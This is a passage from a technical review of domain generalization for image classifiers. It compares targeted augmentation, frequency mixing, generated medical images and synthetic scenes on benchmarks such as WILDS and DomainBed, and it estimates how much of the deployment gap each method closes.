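The first result holds because D domains can provide information about at most D combinations of attributes. The learned weights have no component along the remaining p − D directions. Since the attributes are random, an average share of 1 − D/p of the true weights lies in those directions and is lost. With three hospitals and four attributes, the bound is a quarter, which is almost exactly the excess error in the example.

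Targeted augmentation leaves only the q useful attributes to estimate, so it needs far fewer domains. Its bound holds for any r between 0 and 1 that satisfies D > 2(q + 2)·ln(4Dq)/(1 − r)². Gao and colleagues ran simulations with 5 useful and 500 incidental attributes and γ² = 10. For these settings and 250 training domains, the excess is at least 50% of C with plain training and at most 3.4% with targeted augmentation.

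The bound for targeted augmentation doesn't apply below about 108 domains in that example, and many real datasets have far fewer. The simulations give some evidence for these cases, because targeted augmentation kept a clear advantage outside the range covered by the proofs. They also show that the theory is sometimes too pessimistic about other kinds of augmentation. With 5,000 examples in total instead of 100,000, generic augmentation helped too, because it reduced memorisation of individual examples. Domain-invariant augmentation beat plain training when there were few domains, but not when there were many.

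The theory assumes that training domains and new domains come at random from the same population. This suits a conservation group adding cameras in parks much like the ones it already monitors better than one moving to another continent. *WildIng* (2026) tests wildlife models on a different region from the one in training, where the background and the mix of species both change, so a learned link between habitat and species could mislead the model. Volpi and colleagues' worst-case training would guard against such a link reversing, while Gao and colleagues accept that risk in return for better average performance.

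### Three targeted augmentations

Gao and colleagues designed an augmentation for each of three datasets. Two of these, iWildCam and Camelyon17, belong to the WILDS benchmark.

iWildCam has photos of 182 classes of wildlife from 243 training cameras. The augmentation cuts out the animal with an existing segmentation mask and pastes it onto an empty photo from a camera that has also recorded the same species. This changes the trees and rocks but roughly keeps the habitat. A species that only one camera has recorded gets no new setting, though, because all the permitted backgrounds come from that camera.

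The task in Camelyon17 is to classify whether a small patch of a pathology slide contains a tumour. The training slides come from three hospitals with different stain colours. In those hospitals, colour happens to help separate tumour from healthy tissue, so training encourages a classifier to use it. The hospitals also differ in how advanced their patients' cancers are. This affects how the cells look, which is useful evidence of a tumour.

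Stain colour jitter, which Gao and colleagues took from earlier pathology research, changes the colour without moving or reshaping the cells. It first converts the pixels x into amounts of each stain,

S = −log(x) · W⁻¹,

where W is a fixed matrix describing how the dyes haematoxylin and eosin absorb light. It then rescales and shifts these amounts at random and converts them back:

x′ = exp(−(αS + b)W).

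The factor α lies close to 1 and the shift b close to 0. With a single stain, a pixel that lets through 50% of the light would let through about 47% if α were 1.1. (The published version also adds a tiny constant to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.)

BirdCalls contains five-second recordings from 12 microphones, nine for training and three for testing, which the classifier processes as spectrograms. The augmentation pastes each bird call onto a bird-free recording from the same region, then varies the intensity to imitate different microphone settings. Insects and rain in the background indicate the region, and the regions share almost no bird species.

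The table gives results on new cameras, hospitals and microphones. iWildCam and BirdCalls use macro F1, a score out of 100 that combines missed cases and false alarms for each species and weights rare and common species equally. Camelyon17 uses accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Plain training | Best baseline | Targeted augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 30.2 | 33.3 (RandAugment) | 36.5 |
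| Camelyon17 | 65.2 | 75.3 (RandAugment) | 90.5 |
| BirdCalls | 27.8 | 31.8 (random frequency filters) | 37.8 |

The gains over the best baseline are large compared with the variation between runs. Gao and colleagues repeated each experiment 5 times on iWildCam and 20 times on the other datasets. Accuracy within the training domains also rose, from 89.3% to 96.7% on Camelyon17, so the improvement at the new hospital did not reduce accuracy at the hospitals in the training data.

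Most of the difficulty of the BirdCalls test set comes from the shift between microphones, rather than from the test microphones being harder. On part of the test set, a network trained on other recordings from the test microphones scored 51.9, while one trained on the original microphones scored 23.9.

Four of the baselines encourage a network to ignore the domain. On iWildCam, none beat plain training by more than 0.1 points, and three did worse. This agrees with the theory, but only LISA changes the images, by mixing examples of the same class from different domains. No baseline was a trained image generator, so the experiments don't show how much useful information DDAIG or L2A-OT would erase.

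The researchers chose settings and stopping points using labelled images from additional cameras for iWildCam and from another hospital for Camelyon17, all separate from the test domains. A developer with data from only three hospitals would have to hold one out of training to do the same.

### How much does keeping the habitat help?

Gao and colleagues also tried ignoring habitat, pasting animals onto backgrounds from any training camera and bird calls onto recordings from any region. This lowered the iWildCam score by 1.8 points, from 36.5 to 34.7, and the BirdCalls score by 4.1 points, from 37.8 to 33.7.

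Yet the unselective versions achieved 71% of the gain over plain training on iWildCam and 59% on BirdCalls, and they beat every baseline. This conflicts with the theorem, in which randomising all domain-dependent features is the worst choice. Two differences between the experiments and the theorem probably matter. Real datasets have limited images, and domain-invariant augmentation did better in the simulations too when data were limited. Training also augmented only 50% to 90% of the images, so some animals stayed in their real habitats. A generator that erases habitat is therefore still a risk, but it may remove only part of the benefit.

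Gao and colleagues also tested whether choosing backgrounds by species preserves geography. They used approximate coordinates to paste animals only onto photos from the same country. This scored 36.7, almost the same as the species rule, which suggests that the species records already contain much of the geographical information.

### Smaller gains with better pretraining

The benefit shrinks when the network starts with broader pretraining. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a network pretrained on images and text, targeted augmentation raised its score on iWildCam from 43.5 to 45.5. On Camelyon17 it raised accuracy from 96.0% to 97.1%, removing more than a quarter of the remaining errors. CLIP without targeted augmentation still did better on both datasets than the smaller networks did with it.

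In *Connect Later*, Qu and Xie (2024) separate the contributions of pretraining and targeted augmentation. They pretrain a network without labels, then use targeted augmentation while training it on the labelled source images.

| Training | iWildCam (macro F1) | Camelyon17 (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30.4 | 65.2 |
| Targeted augmentation only | 36.1 | 90.5 |
| Pretraining only | 31.2 | 91.4 |
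| Both | 36.9 | 94.9 |

On Camelyon17, pretraining on unlabelled slides helped slightly more than stain jitter, and nobody had to specify that colour was incidental. Pretraining did little on iWildCam, but the network there was pretrained on ImageNet, so the result doesn't show that pretraining on unlabelled camera-trap photos would help as little. Pretraining can also require data from the target domain, which makes it a form of domain adaptation.

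### Someone has to know what is incidental

Targeted augmentation uses knowledge of the task to make up for missing domains. Someone has to decide, for example, that stain colour is incidental and cell shape is not, and then find a way to change the colour without changing the shape. This requires segmentation masks for iWildCam, boxes around each call for BirdCalls, and knowledge of stain chemistry for Camelyon17.

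Astronomy is a favourable case because the relevant physics is known, whereas few differences between hospitals have known equations. Experts can label only bright, nearby objects, but most objects a classifier must sort are faint and distant. Qu and Xie therefore recalculate how a labelled object's brightness over time would look from further away. Classification accuracy on the full population was 61.3% with plain training, 67.5% with this augmentation alone, 67.8% with pretraining alone and 79.9% with both.

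Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces*, try to avoid designing an augmentation for each dataset. Their method, Frequency-Pixel Connect, alters the wave patterns that make up an image. Each has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Amplitudes mostly carry appearance, while phases carry much of the layout. The method takes an image x₁ and another image x₂ from a different domain and mixes their amplitudes within part of the spectrum,

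A_mix = (1 − λ) · A(x₁) + λ · A(x₂),

while keeping the phases of x₁. This produces an image x_f, which can be blurred or contain artefacts. To restore detail, the method also blends the original pixels and combines the results:

x_p = (1 − λ₁) · x₁ + λ₁ · x₂,

x_new = (1 − λ₂) · x_f + λ₂ · x_p.

If λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.4, the final image includes a copy of x₂ at 16% strength but keeps the label of x₁.

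*D-GAP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same team, uses the classifier's gradient to set the mixing strength for each frequency. It computes how strongly the loss responds to each amplitude of x₁ and mixes in more of x₂ where the response is larger. Unlike in adversarial augmentation, the gradient determines which frequencies change most, while a real image from another domain supplies the change.

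The table compares both methods with Qu and Xie's combination of pretraining and hand-designed augmentation, using the same measures as before.

| Method | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | BirdCalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network, no augmentation | 31.2 | 91.4 | 30.1 |
| Pixel blending only | 29.1 | 69.8 | 32.4 |
| Amplitude mixing only | 34.2 | 95.3 | 35.1 |
| Frequency-Pixel Connect | 36.3 | 96.3 | 38.3 |
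| D-GAP | 36.8 | 96.4 | 40.7 |
| Pretraining and hand-designed augmentation | 36.9 | 94.9 | – |

Frequency-Pixel Connect clearly reduces the design work, since it needs no masks or stain chemistry. On Camelyon17, it did better than stain jitter when both started from the same kind of pretrained network. Its 96.3% shouldn't be compared with Gao and colleagues' 90.5%, however, because pretraining alone had already reached 91.4%. Its abstract also reports that it outperforms hand-designed augmentations, but its 36.3 on iWildCam is slightly below the 36.5 that Gao and colleagues obtained without the extra pretraining method. D-GAP roughly matches the hand-designed version on iWildCam.

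Camera traps are also where the method's assumption is most doubtful. Mixing amplitudes assumes that appearance is incidental, but the texture of leaves or dry grass helps to identify a habitat. The method draws its second image from any other training domain, so it can mix a savanna with a rainforest. A natural test would be to restrict the choice to cameras that have recorded the same species, but neither paper reports one. Both papers acknowledge that their mixing may slightly disturb features that matter for the class.

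The two teams even disagree about whether background habitat is useful for classification. The appendices of both frequency papers describe it as often uninformative, but cite Gao and colleagues, whose experiment found that preserving it helped. Since researchers can disagree about habitat, a developer may well misjudge which features matter in images from an unfamiliar scanner.

D-GAP's gradient doesn't directly identify incidental features either, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A classifier may respond strongly to a frequency because it reveals the camera or because it reveals the animal. They checked whether the frequencies the classifier is most sensitive to depend more on the domain or on the class. On Office-Home, the top 10% overlapped by 0.304 between images of different classes from the same domain, and by 0.277 between images of the same class from different domains, on a scale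 from 0 to 1. This suggests that the domain matters more, but the difference is small. Replacing the gradient with a fixed preference for low frequencies lowered the score by 0.8 points on iWildCam, 0.3 on Camelyon17 and 2.3 on BirdCalls, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on the gradient.

These methods also shift some of the expert's work to tuning. Wang and colleagues found that results on new domains depend on the mixing ratios, and they chose other settings by performance on labelled validation images from outside the training domains. D-GAP is less sensitive to the ratios and has a recommended range of 0.2 to 0.6 for each, but a training step takes 3.7 times as long as in plain training. A hospital with an unfamiliar scanner can reasonably try these methods first without an expert, but it still needs labelled slides from outside the training domains to confirm that they have kept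 the diagnostic features.

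## How much of the deployment gap do synthetic domains close?

A developer with labelled images from a new site can measure how much an augmentation helped there. A gain of five points means little by itself, since it could be nearly all of the accuracy lost at the new site or only a tenth of it. A more useful figure is the share of the deployment gap that the method closes:

share closed = (A′_new − A_new) / (A_source − A_new).

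A_source is the accuracy of plain training on held-out source data, A_new is its accuracy on new domains, and A′_new is the other method's accuracy on the same new domains. Suppose plain training scores 90% at the original hospitals and 70% at a new one. A method that scores 75% at the new hospital closes 5 of the 20 percentage points, or a quarter of the gap.

The denominator always comes from plain training, so a method can't raise its share by losing accuracy at the original hospitals. The share can exceed 100% when a method does better at the new hospital than plain training did at the old ones.

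### Equal tuning on DomainBed

An estimate of how much of the gap a method closes is only as reliable as the plain-training baseline it is measured against. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) warned that differences in tuning could be mistaken for differences between methods. They built DomainBed, a test suite with seven datasets and, at first, nine training methods. Every method used the same networks and was tried with 20 random settings for each held-out domain. They repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

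They also compared three ways of choosing among the 20 trained models. The first uses validation images from the source domains. The second holds out each source domain in turn, trains on the others, and picks the settings that do best on average. The third, the "oracle", uses labelled images from the target domain, which a real developer would not have. They limited this advantage by testing each choice of settings on those images only once, at the end of training.

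The table gives accuracy in per cent. TerraIncognita contains wildlife photos from four camera locations.

| Model chosen with | Plain, PACS | Plain, TerraIncognita | Plain, all seven datasets | Best other method, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation images | 85.7 | 47.2 | 67.0 | 67.2 |
| Held-out source domains | 83.3 | 46.2 | 63.8 | 64.7 |
| Target images (oracle) | 87.1 | 52.7 | 68.9 | 69.4 |

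No method beat plain training's average by more than a point. On TerraIncognita, choosing the model with target images added 5.5 points to plain training, more than the gain reported for most specialised methods. The effect was much larger on Colored MNIST, where the link between colour and label changes between domains. There, IRM scored 51.8% when chosen on source images and 70.2% when chosen on target images. This matters for DDAIG because its paper doesn't explain how λ was chosen for each target.

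*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) is one of several recent papers to say that DomainBed showed earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who introduced DomainBed, were more careful, writing that their result does not refute earlier work because some competing methods might also improve with a bigger network and better tuning.

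DomainBed's results do not show that augmentation fails, either. Its plain training already includes random crops, mirroring, colour jitter and occasional conversion to grey. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) had to remove these edits to measure what individual augmentations add on PACS and Office-Home. Of the nine original methods, only Mixup makes new images, by blending pairs of images and their labels. The first release did not include DDAIG or L2A-OT.

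Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reached 67.5% on Office-Home with plain training, compared with 65.5% for DDAIG, the best published result they found. Their plain training scored 2.8 points higher than the DDAIG paper's plain training on Office-Home and 6.2 points higher on PACS. DDAIG itself improved on its paper's plain training by only 0.8 and 3.6 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit their higher scores to a larger network (a ResNet-50), stronger augmentation and tuning, but they don't separate the three effects.

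### How augmentation methods stand now

*One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) and *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) both still followed DomainBed's rules and chose their models with source validation images. The second also tested on iWildCam, which has many more cameras than TerraIncognita.

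*Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* (2025) reports results for many methods under these rules, all with a ResNet-50. The table gives accuracy in per cent for plain training, three methods that vary style, suppress style or blend images, and the paper's own method, GGA. The average also includes VLCS.

| Method | PACS | Office-Home | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average of five |
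|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 84.2 | 67.6 | 46.1 | 43.8 | 63.8 |
| Mixup | 84.6 | 68.1 | 47.9 | 39.2 | 63.4 |
| MixStyle | 85.2 | 60.4 | 44.0 | 34.0 | 60.3 |
| SagNet | 86.3 | 68.1 | 48.6 | 40.3 | 64.2 |
| GGA | 87.3 | 68.5 | 50.6 | 45.2 | 66.3 |

MixStyle gains a point on PACS but loses seven on Office-Home and almost ten on DomainNet. SagNet, which trains a network to be less sensitive to style, does slightly better than plain training overall. GGA does best of the five without making any new images. Early in training, it searches for weights at which the gradients from the source domains agree.

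These standings are less current than the paper's date suggests, because *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* copied many of the older methods' scores from earlier papers. It lists plain training at 84.2% on PACS and 43.8% on DomainNet, compared with 85.7% and 41.2% in the original DomainBed study. A method's one-point lead may therefore only reflect a weaker baseline.

We can't calculate the share of the gap closed from these target accuracies alone, because we also need accuracy on held-out source images. But source accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the gap for plain training on PACS is at most 15.8 points, and SagNet's gain of 2.1 points closes at least 13% of it. On DomainNet, SagNet's share is negative.

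On Office-Home and TerraIncognita, PAPT++ with its pretrained generator improved on plain training more than any other method in the table. Some of that gain may come from web images in the generator's pretraining data that resemble the test images.

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) report in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* that networks pretrained on web-scale data have "dramatically improved benchmark results". They divided the DomainBed test images into those the pretrained network had learned well and those it had learned badly. Recent methods excelled on the first group, but every method they tested struggled on the second. Having similar images in the pretraining data was not enough for good performance if the network had learned them badly. Results on the second group are probably the better guide to how a classifier would perform at a hospital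 with an unusual stain.

### The gap on data from real cameras and hospitals

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubted that their own datasets were realistic, since the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to collect and label a few. They suggested testing on medical images from different hospitals and on self-driving cars in different cities.

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) put together ten datasets of this kind in *WILDS*, with help from experts in each field. Six contain images, and the table gives the scores from plain training on five of them. It omits the sixth, PovertyMap, which uses a different scale. All scores are out of 100, but the iWildCam score is macro F1 and the FMoW score is the accuracy in the region where accuracy is lowest.

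| Dataset | Task | What is new in the test | In-domain | New domains | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Identify animals | Cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Detect tumour tissue | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| RxRx1 | Identify a genetic change in cells | Experimental batches | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 |
| GlobalWheat | Find heads of wheat | Fields in other regions | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
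| FMoW | Classify land use from satellites | Later years | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |

These gaps are larger than typical because Koh and colleagues selected datasets in which the shift caused a large drop in performance. They left out the driving dataset BDD100K, for instance, because moving to new locations did not substantially lower object recognition performance, which left little gap for a synthetic domain to close.

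"In-domain" also means different things for different datasets. For iWildCam and Camelyon17, it means held-out images from the training cameras or hospitals, as in the definition of the deployment gap. For the other three datasets, Koh and colleagues added some images from the test domains to the training set and measured accuracy on the test domains again. This separates the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the new images.

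*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) reports that a wheat detector scored 77.8 on photos of fields like those in training and 50.5 on photos of new fields, a deployment gap of 27.3 points. A detector trained partly on the new fields reached only 63.3 there, and the gap measured that way is 13.7 points. About half of the deployment gap would therefore remain without any shift, perhaps because densely packed wheat is harder to detect. A method that gained five points would close 18% of the first gap and 36% of the second.

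### What augmentation has recovered

Sagawa and colleagues trained networks with and without ordinary augmentation (RandAugment, which makes random edits, and Cutout, which blanks out part of an image). Their results let us calculate directly how much of the deployment gap augmentation closes. On PovertyMap, networks predict wealth from satellite images and are scored by the correlation between predicted and actual wealth, where 1 is perfect.

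| Dataset | Plain, in-domain | Plain, new domains | Augmented, new domains | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 85.8 | 70.8 | 82.0 | 75% |
| iWildCam | 46.7 | 30.6 | 32.2 | 10% |
| FMoW | 59.3 | 33.7 | 34.8 | 4% |
| PovertyMap | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.49 | −7% |

The Camelyon17 result makes sense because some of RandAugment's edits change colours, which imitates differences in stain. None of its edits imitate the differences between two forests or the changes in a city over five years.

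The 75% is a rough figure. Accuracy at the new hospital varied between runs with a standard deviation of more than seven points, both with and without augmentation. The size of the gap is also uncertain, since Sagawa and colleagues found 15.0 points for plain training and Koh and colleagues found 22.9. The same gain of 11.2 points would close only 49% of the larger gap.

Augmentation designed for the task does better. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, stain jitter closed 105% of the gap on Camelyon17 by the same calculation. Pasting animals onto new backgrounds closed about 38% of the gap on iWildCam. The iWildCam figure assumes that plain training scored 47 in-domain, as it did in the WILDS papers.

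For wildlife cameras, labelled photos from more locations closed far more of the gap than edited images did. Sagawa and colleagues added labelled photos from 3,215 other camera traps, none of them in the test set, and the score on the test cameras rose to 44.0, closing 83% of the gap. When they added the same photos without labels, none of the methods they tried did better than ordinary training with augmentation.

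### Generated images in medicine

Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, tested whether a diffusion model can supply the variety missing from medical training images. They trained it on the available images, with diagnoses for the labelled ones, and then generated new images for each diagnosis. In some versions they also specified the hospital or the patient's sex, so they could generate more images of groups with few real ones. They trained the classifier on real images, generated images or a mixture.

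The pathology test used Camelyon17, with a diffusion model trained on 302,436 labelled patches and about 1.8 million unlabelled ones, all from the three training hospitals. The best version applied colour jitter to the generated patches. At the new hospital, its accuracy was 48.5% higher in relative terms than with no augmentation, and 3.2% higher than with colour jitter on real patches alone.

If accuracy without augmentation is 1, the full method scores 1.485 and colour jitter alone scores 1.485/1.032, or 1.439. Colour jitter therefore accounts for 0.439/0.485, or about nine tenths, of the improvement. The diffusion model contributed the remaining tenth, with the help of 1.8 million patches that the colour-jitter classifier had not used.

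The size of the improvement depends heavily on the baseline. The 2023 preprint of the same paper reported a gain of 7.7 percentage points over the baseline at the test hospital. A relative gain of 48.5% would be at least 24 points, since guessing gets half of the patches right, so the two versions evidently compared different things. The advantage over colour jitter is a more reliable indication of what generation adds.

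The chest X-ray test is a better example of generalisation. Ktena and colleagues trained both the generator and the classifier only on 201,055 images from the CheXpert collection, then tested on 17,723 images from another collection, ChestX-ray14. They measured AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random X-ray with a condition higher than a random one without it. Averaged over five conditions, AUC rose by a relative 5.2% on ChestX-ray14, a larger improvement than on CheXpert.

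Results varied widely around that average. AUC rose by 21.1% for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, but barely changed for atelectasis, a partly collapsed lung. Cardiomegaly may be easier to generate convincingly because it changes a large, easily seen outline, though the study did not test this explanation. Surprisingly, the classifier did best when it trained on generated X-rays alone. Calculating what share of the gap these relative gains close would require the underlying scores.

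The third test used skin photos from the United States, Australia and Colombia. Sensitivity to high-risk conditions rose by 63.5% on the Australian photos, the largest relative gain in the study. But the diffusion model had also trained on unlabelled photos from Australia and Colombia, so this was domain adaptation. The figure also comes from a version of the training set in which the researchers deliberately kept at most 100 images of the less common sex.

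Even specialists find it hard to check whether a generated medical image preserves its label. Three dermatologists examined 488 generated skin photos and judged only half of them good enough for a diagnosis. Their first diagnosis matched the intended condition 56% of the time. On a set of real photos, dermatologists agreed with their colleagues' combined diagnosis only 54% of the time, so the generated images may be about as ambiguous as real ones. An image can also still help a classifier even if a specialist would want a better photo.

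### From simulated scenes to real ones

Computer graphics can supply whole training sets, complete with the position of every object, but a network trained on simulated scenes still has to work on real photos. This is harder for object detectors, which have to find each object as well as name it. Cropping an image can cut off a head of wheat while its label stays in place, so Sagawa and colleagues used no augmentation on GlobalWheat.

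*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on this transfer. One of its examples is a detector for military vehicles, of which few real photos are available. Heslinga and colleagues improved detection by adding a large set of simulated vehicles to a small set of real images, and improved it further by making the simulated scenes more varied.

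Several studies in the review found that adding variety helped more than adding realism. Developers can vary the lighting, textures, backgrounds and poses so widely that real scenes look like one more variation. This fits the finding that styles from paintings beat styles from real street photos on street scenes. But the variety has to be in the right properties. For example, the strength of fine detail varies less among synthetic images than among real ones. A method called PASTA therefore randomly changes the strength of the wave patterns in each image while keeping their positions, which significantly improved detection on real photos.

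A few real images can also make a large difference. In their review, Hofmeijer and colleagues suggest that these images correct shortcuts the detector learned from simulation, such as relying on a rendering artefact that appears on every simulated vehicle. They cite evidence that detectors trained on real and on simulated images differ mainly in their later layers, which combine simple patterns into objects. If so, a small real set could correct how the network combines patterns already learned from simulation. They treat this as an open question.

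For driving, the StyleMixDG recipe gained almost 15 points on real street photos after training on scenes from a video game. To calculate what share of the deployment gap that closes, we would also need plain training's score on held-out game scenes. Even then, the estimate could be off, because the game's streets might be easier or harder to label than real ones. A better comparison would be a similar network trained on real photos from the test cities. Networks with much larger pretraining score far higher in the same kind of test, which suggests that style transfer leaves much of the gap open.

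### Why benchmark gains may not carry over

Good results on sketches are weak evidence that a method will work in a new hospital. Sagawa and colleagues tested this with FixMatch, an adaptation method that guesses labels for unlabelled images and then trains on strongly altered copies of them. It did very well on DomainNet's shift from photos to sketches. At the new hospital in Camelyon17, the same implementation scored 71.0% even though it had trained on unlabelled slides from that hospital, while plain training with augmentation scored 82.0%. Most of the other adaptation methods also beat plain training on the sketches but failed to beat it on most WILDS datasets.

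One reason is that different shifts make different cues unreliable. Relying on shape helps with sketches, but an X-ray from a new machine may have the same outlines with different contrast, or include a marker that one hospital places on its sickest patients' images. *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* lists scanner artefacts among the shortcuts that medical classifiers learn. A generator trained on the same X-rays can reproduce the artefact along with the disease, and the synthetic images then strengthen the shortcut.

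Class frequencies change as well, and altering the appearance of images can't correct for that. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of harmless skin marks and 60% of cancers. If cancers make up 10% of the images, overall accuracy is 87%. At a clinic where they make up 40%, it falls to 78%, even though the classifier is just as accurate on each kind of image. This problem was severe in the skin photos in Ktena and colleagues' study, where the two most common conditions in the Australian set were both cancers and the American training set had few examples of either.

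Camelyon17 avoids this difficulty because its training and test patches are split almost evenly between tumour and healthy tissue. Much of its shift is also in stain colour, so it is probably the most favourable real case for augmentation. The 75% and 105% above come from this dataset. Augmentation should close less of the gap at a hospital where the scanner, patients and mix of diseases all change at once.

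Labels can also follow different rules. CheXpert and ChestX-ray14 were labelled separately, using separate definitions, so the same X-ray might count as positive in one and negative in the other. Conditions also occur together much less often in ChestX-ray14 than in CheXpert, where fluid around the lungs accompanies about half of the cases of some other conditions. A classifier trained on CheXpert can learn to treat the fluid as a sign of those conditions. If two hospitals would disagree about 5% of images, a classifier that perfectly followed the first hospital's rules would score 95% at the second. Synthetic images can't recover those five points, because the classifier already reads the images correctly.

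Accuracy on synthetic images can't show whether those images cover the real shift. A developer might generate slides in ten stain colours, train on eight and score 95% on the other two. If the hospital's new scanner blurs its images, accuracy there will fall while the 95% stays the same. Hofmeijer and colleagues note that wider training data does not guarantee coverage of the conditions in which a detector will be used, since nobody can anticipate all of them. They also describe studies that use generated images for testing. These tests can reveal weaknesses to fog or darkness and sometimes predict real performance well, but their reliability depends on how accurate the simulation is.

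A modest number of real images can reveal a failure that synthetic images do not. Suppose a classifier scored 95% in development but scores 80% on 200 randomly chosen, labelled images from the new site. The margin of error on the 80% is about 5.5 points, which is too large to choose between two augmentation methods a point apart but small enough to show that accuracy has fallen substantially.
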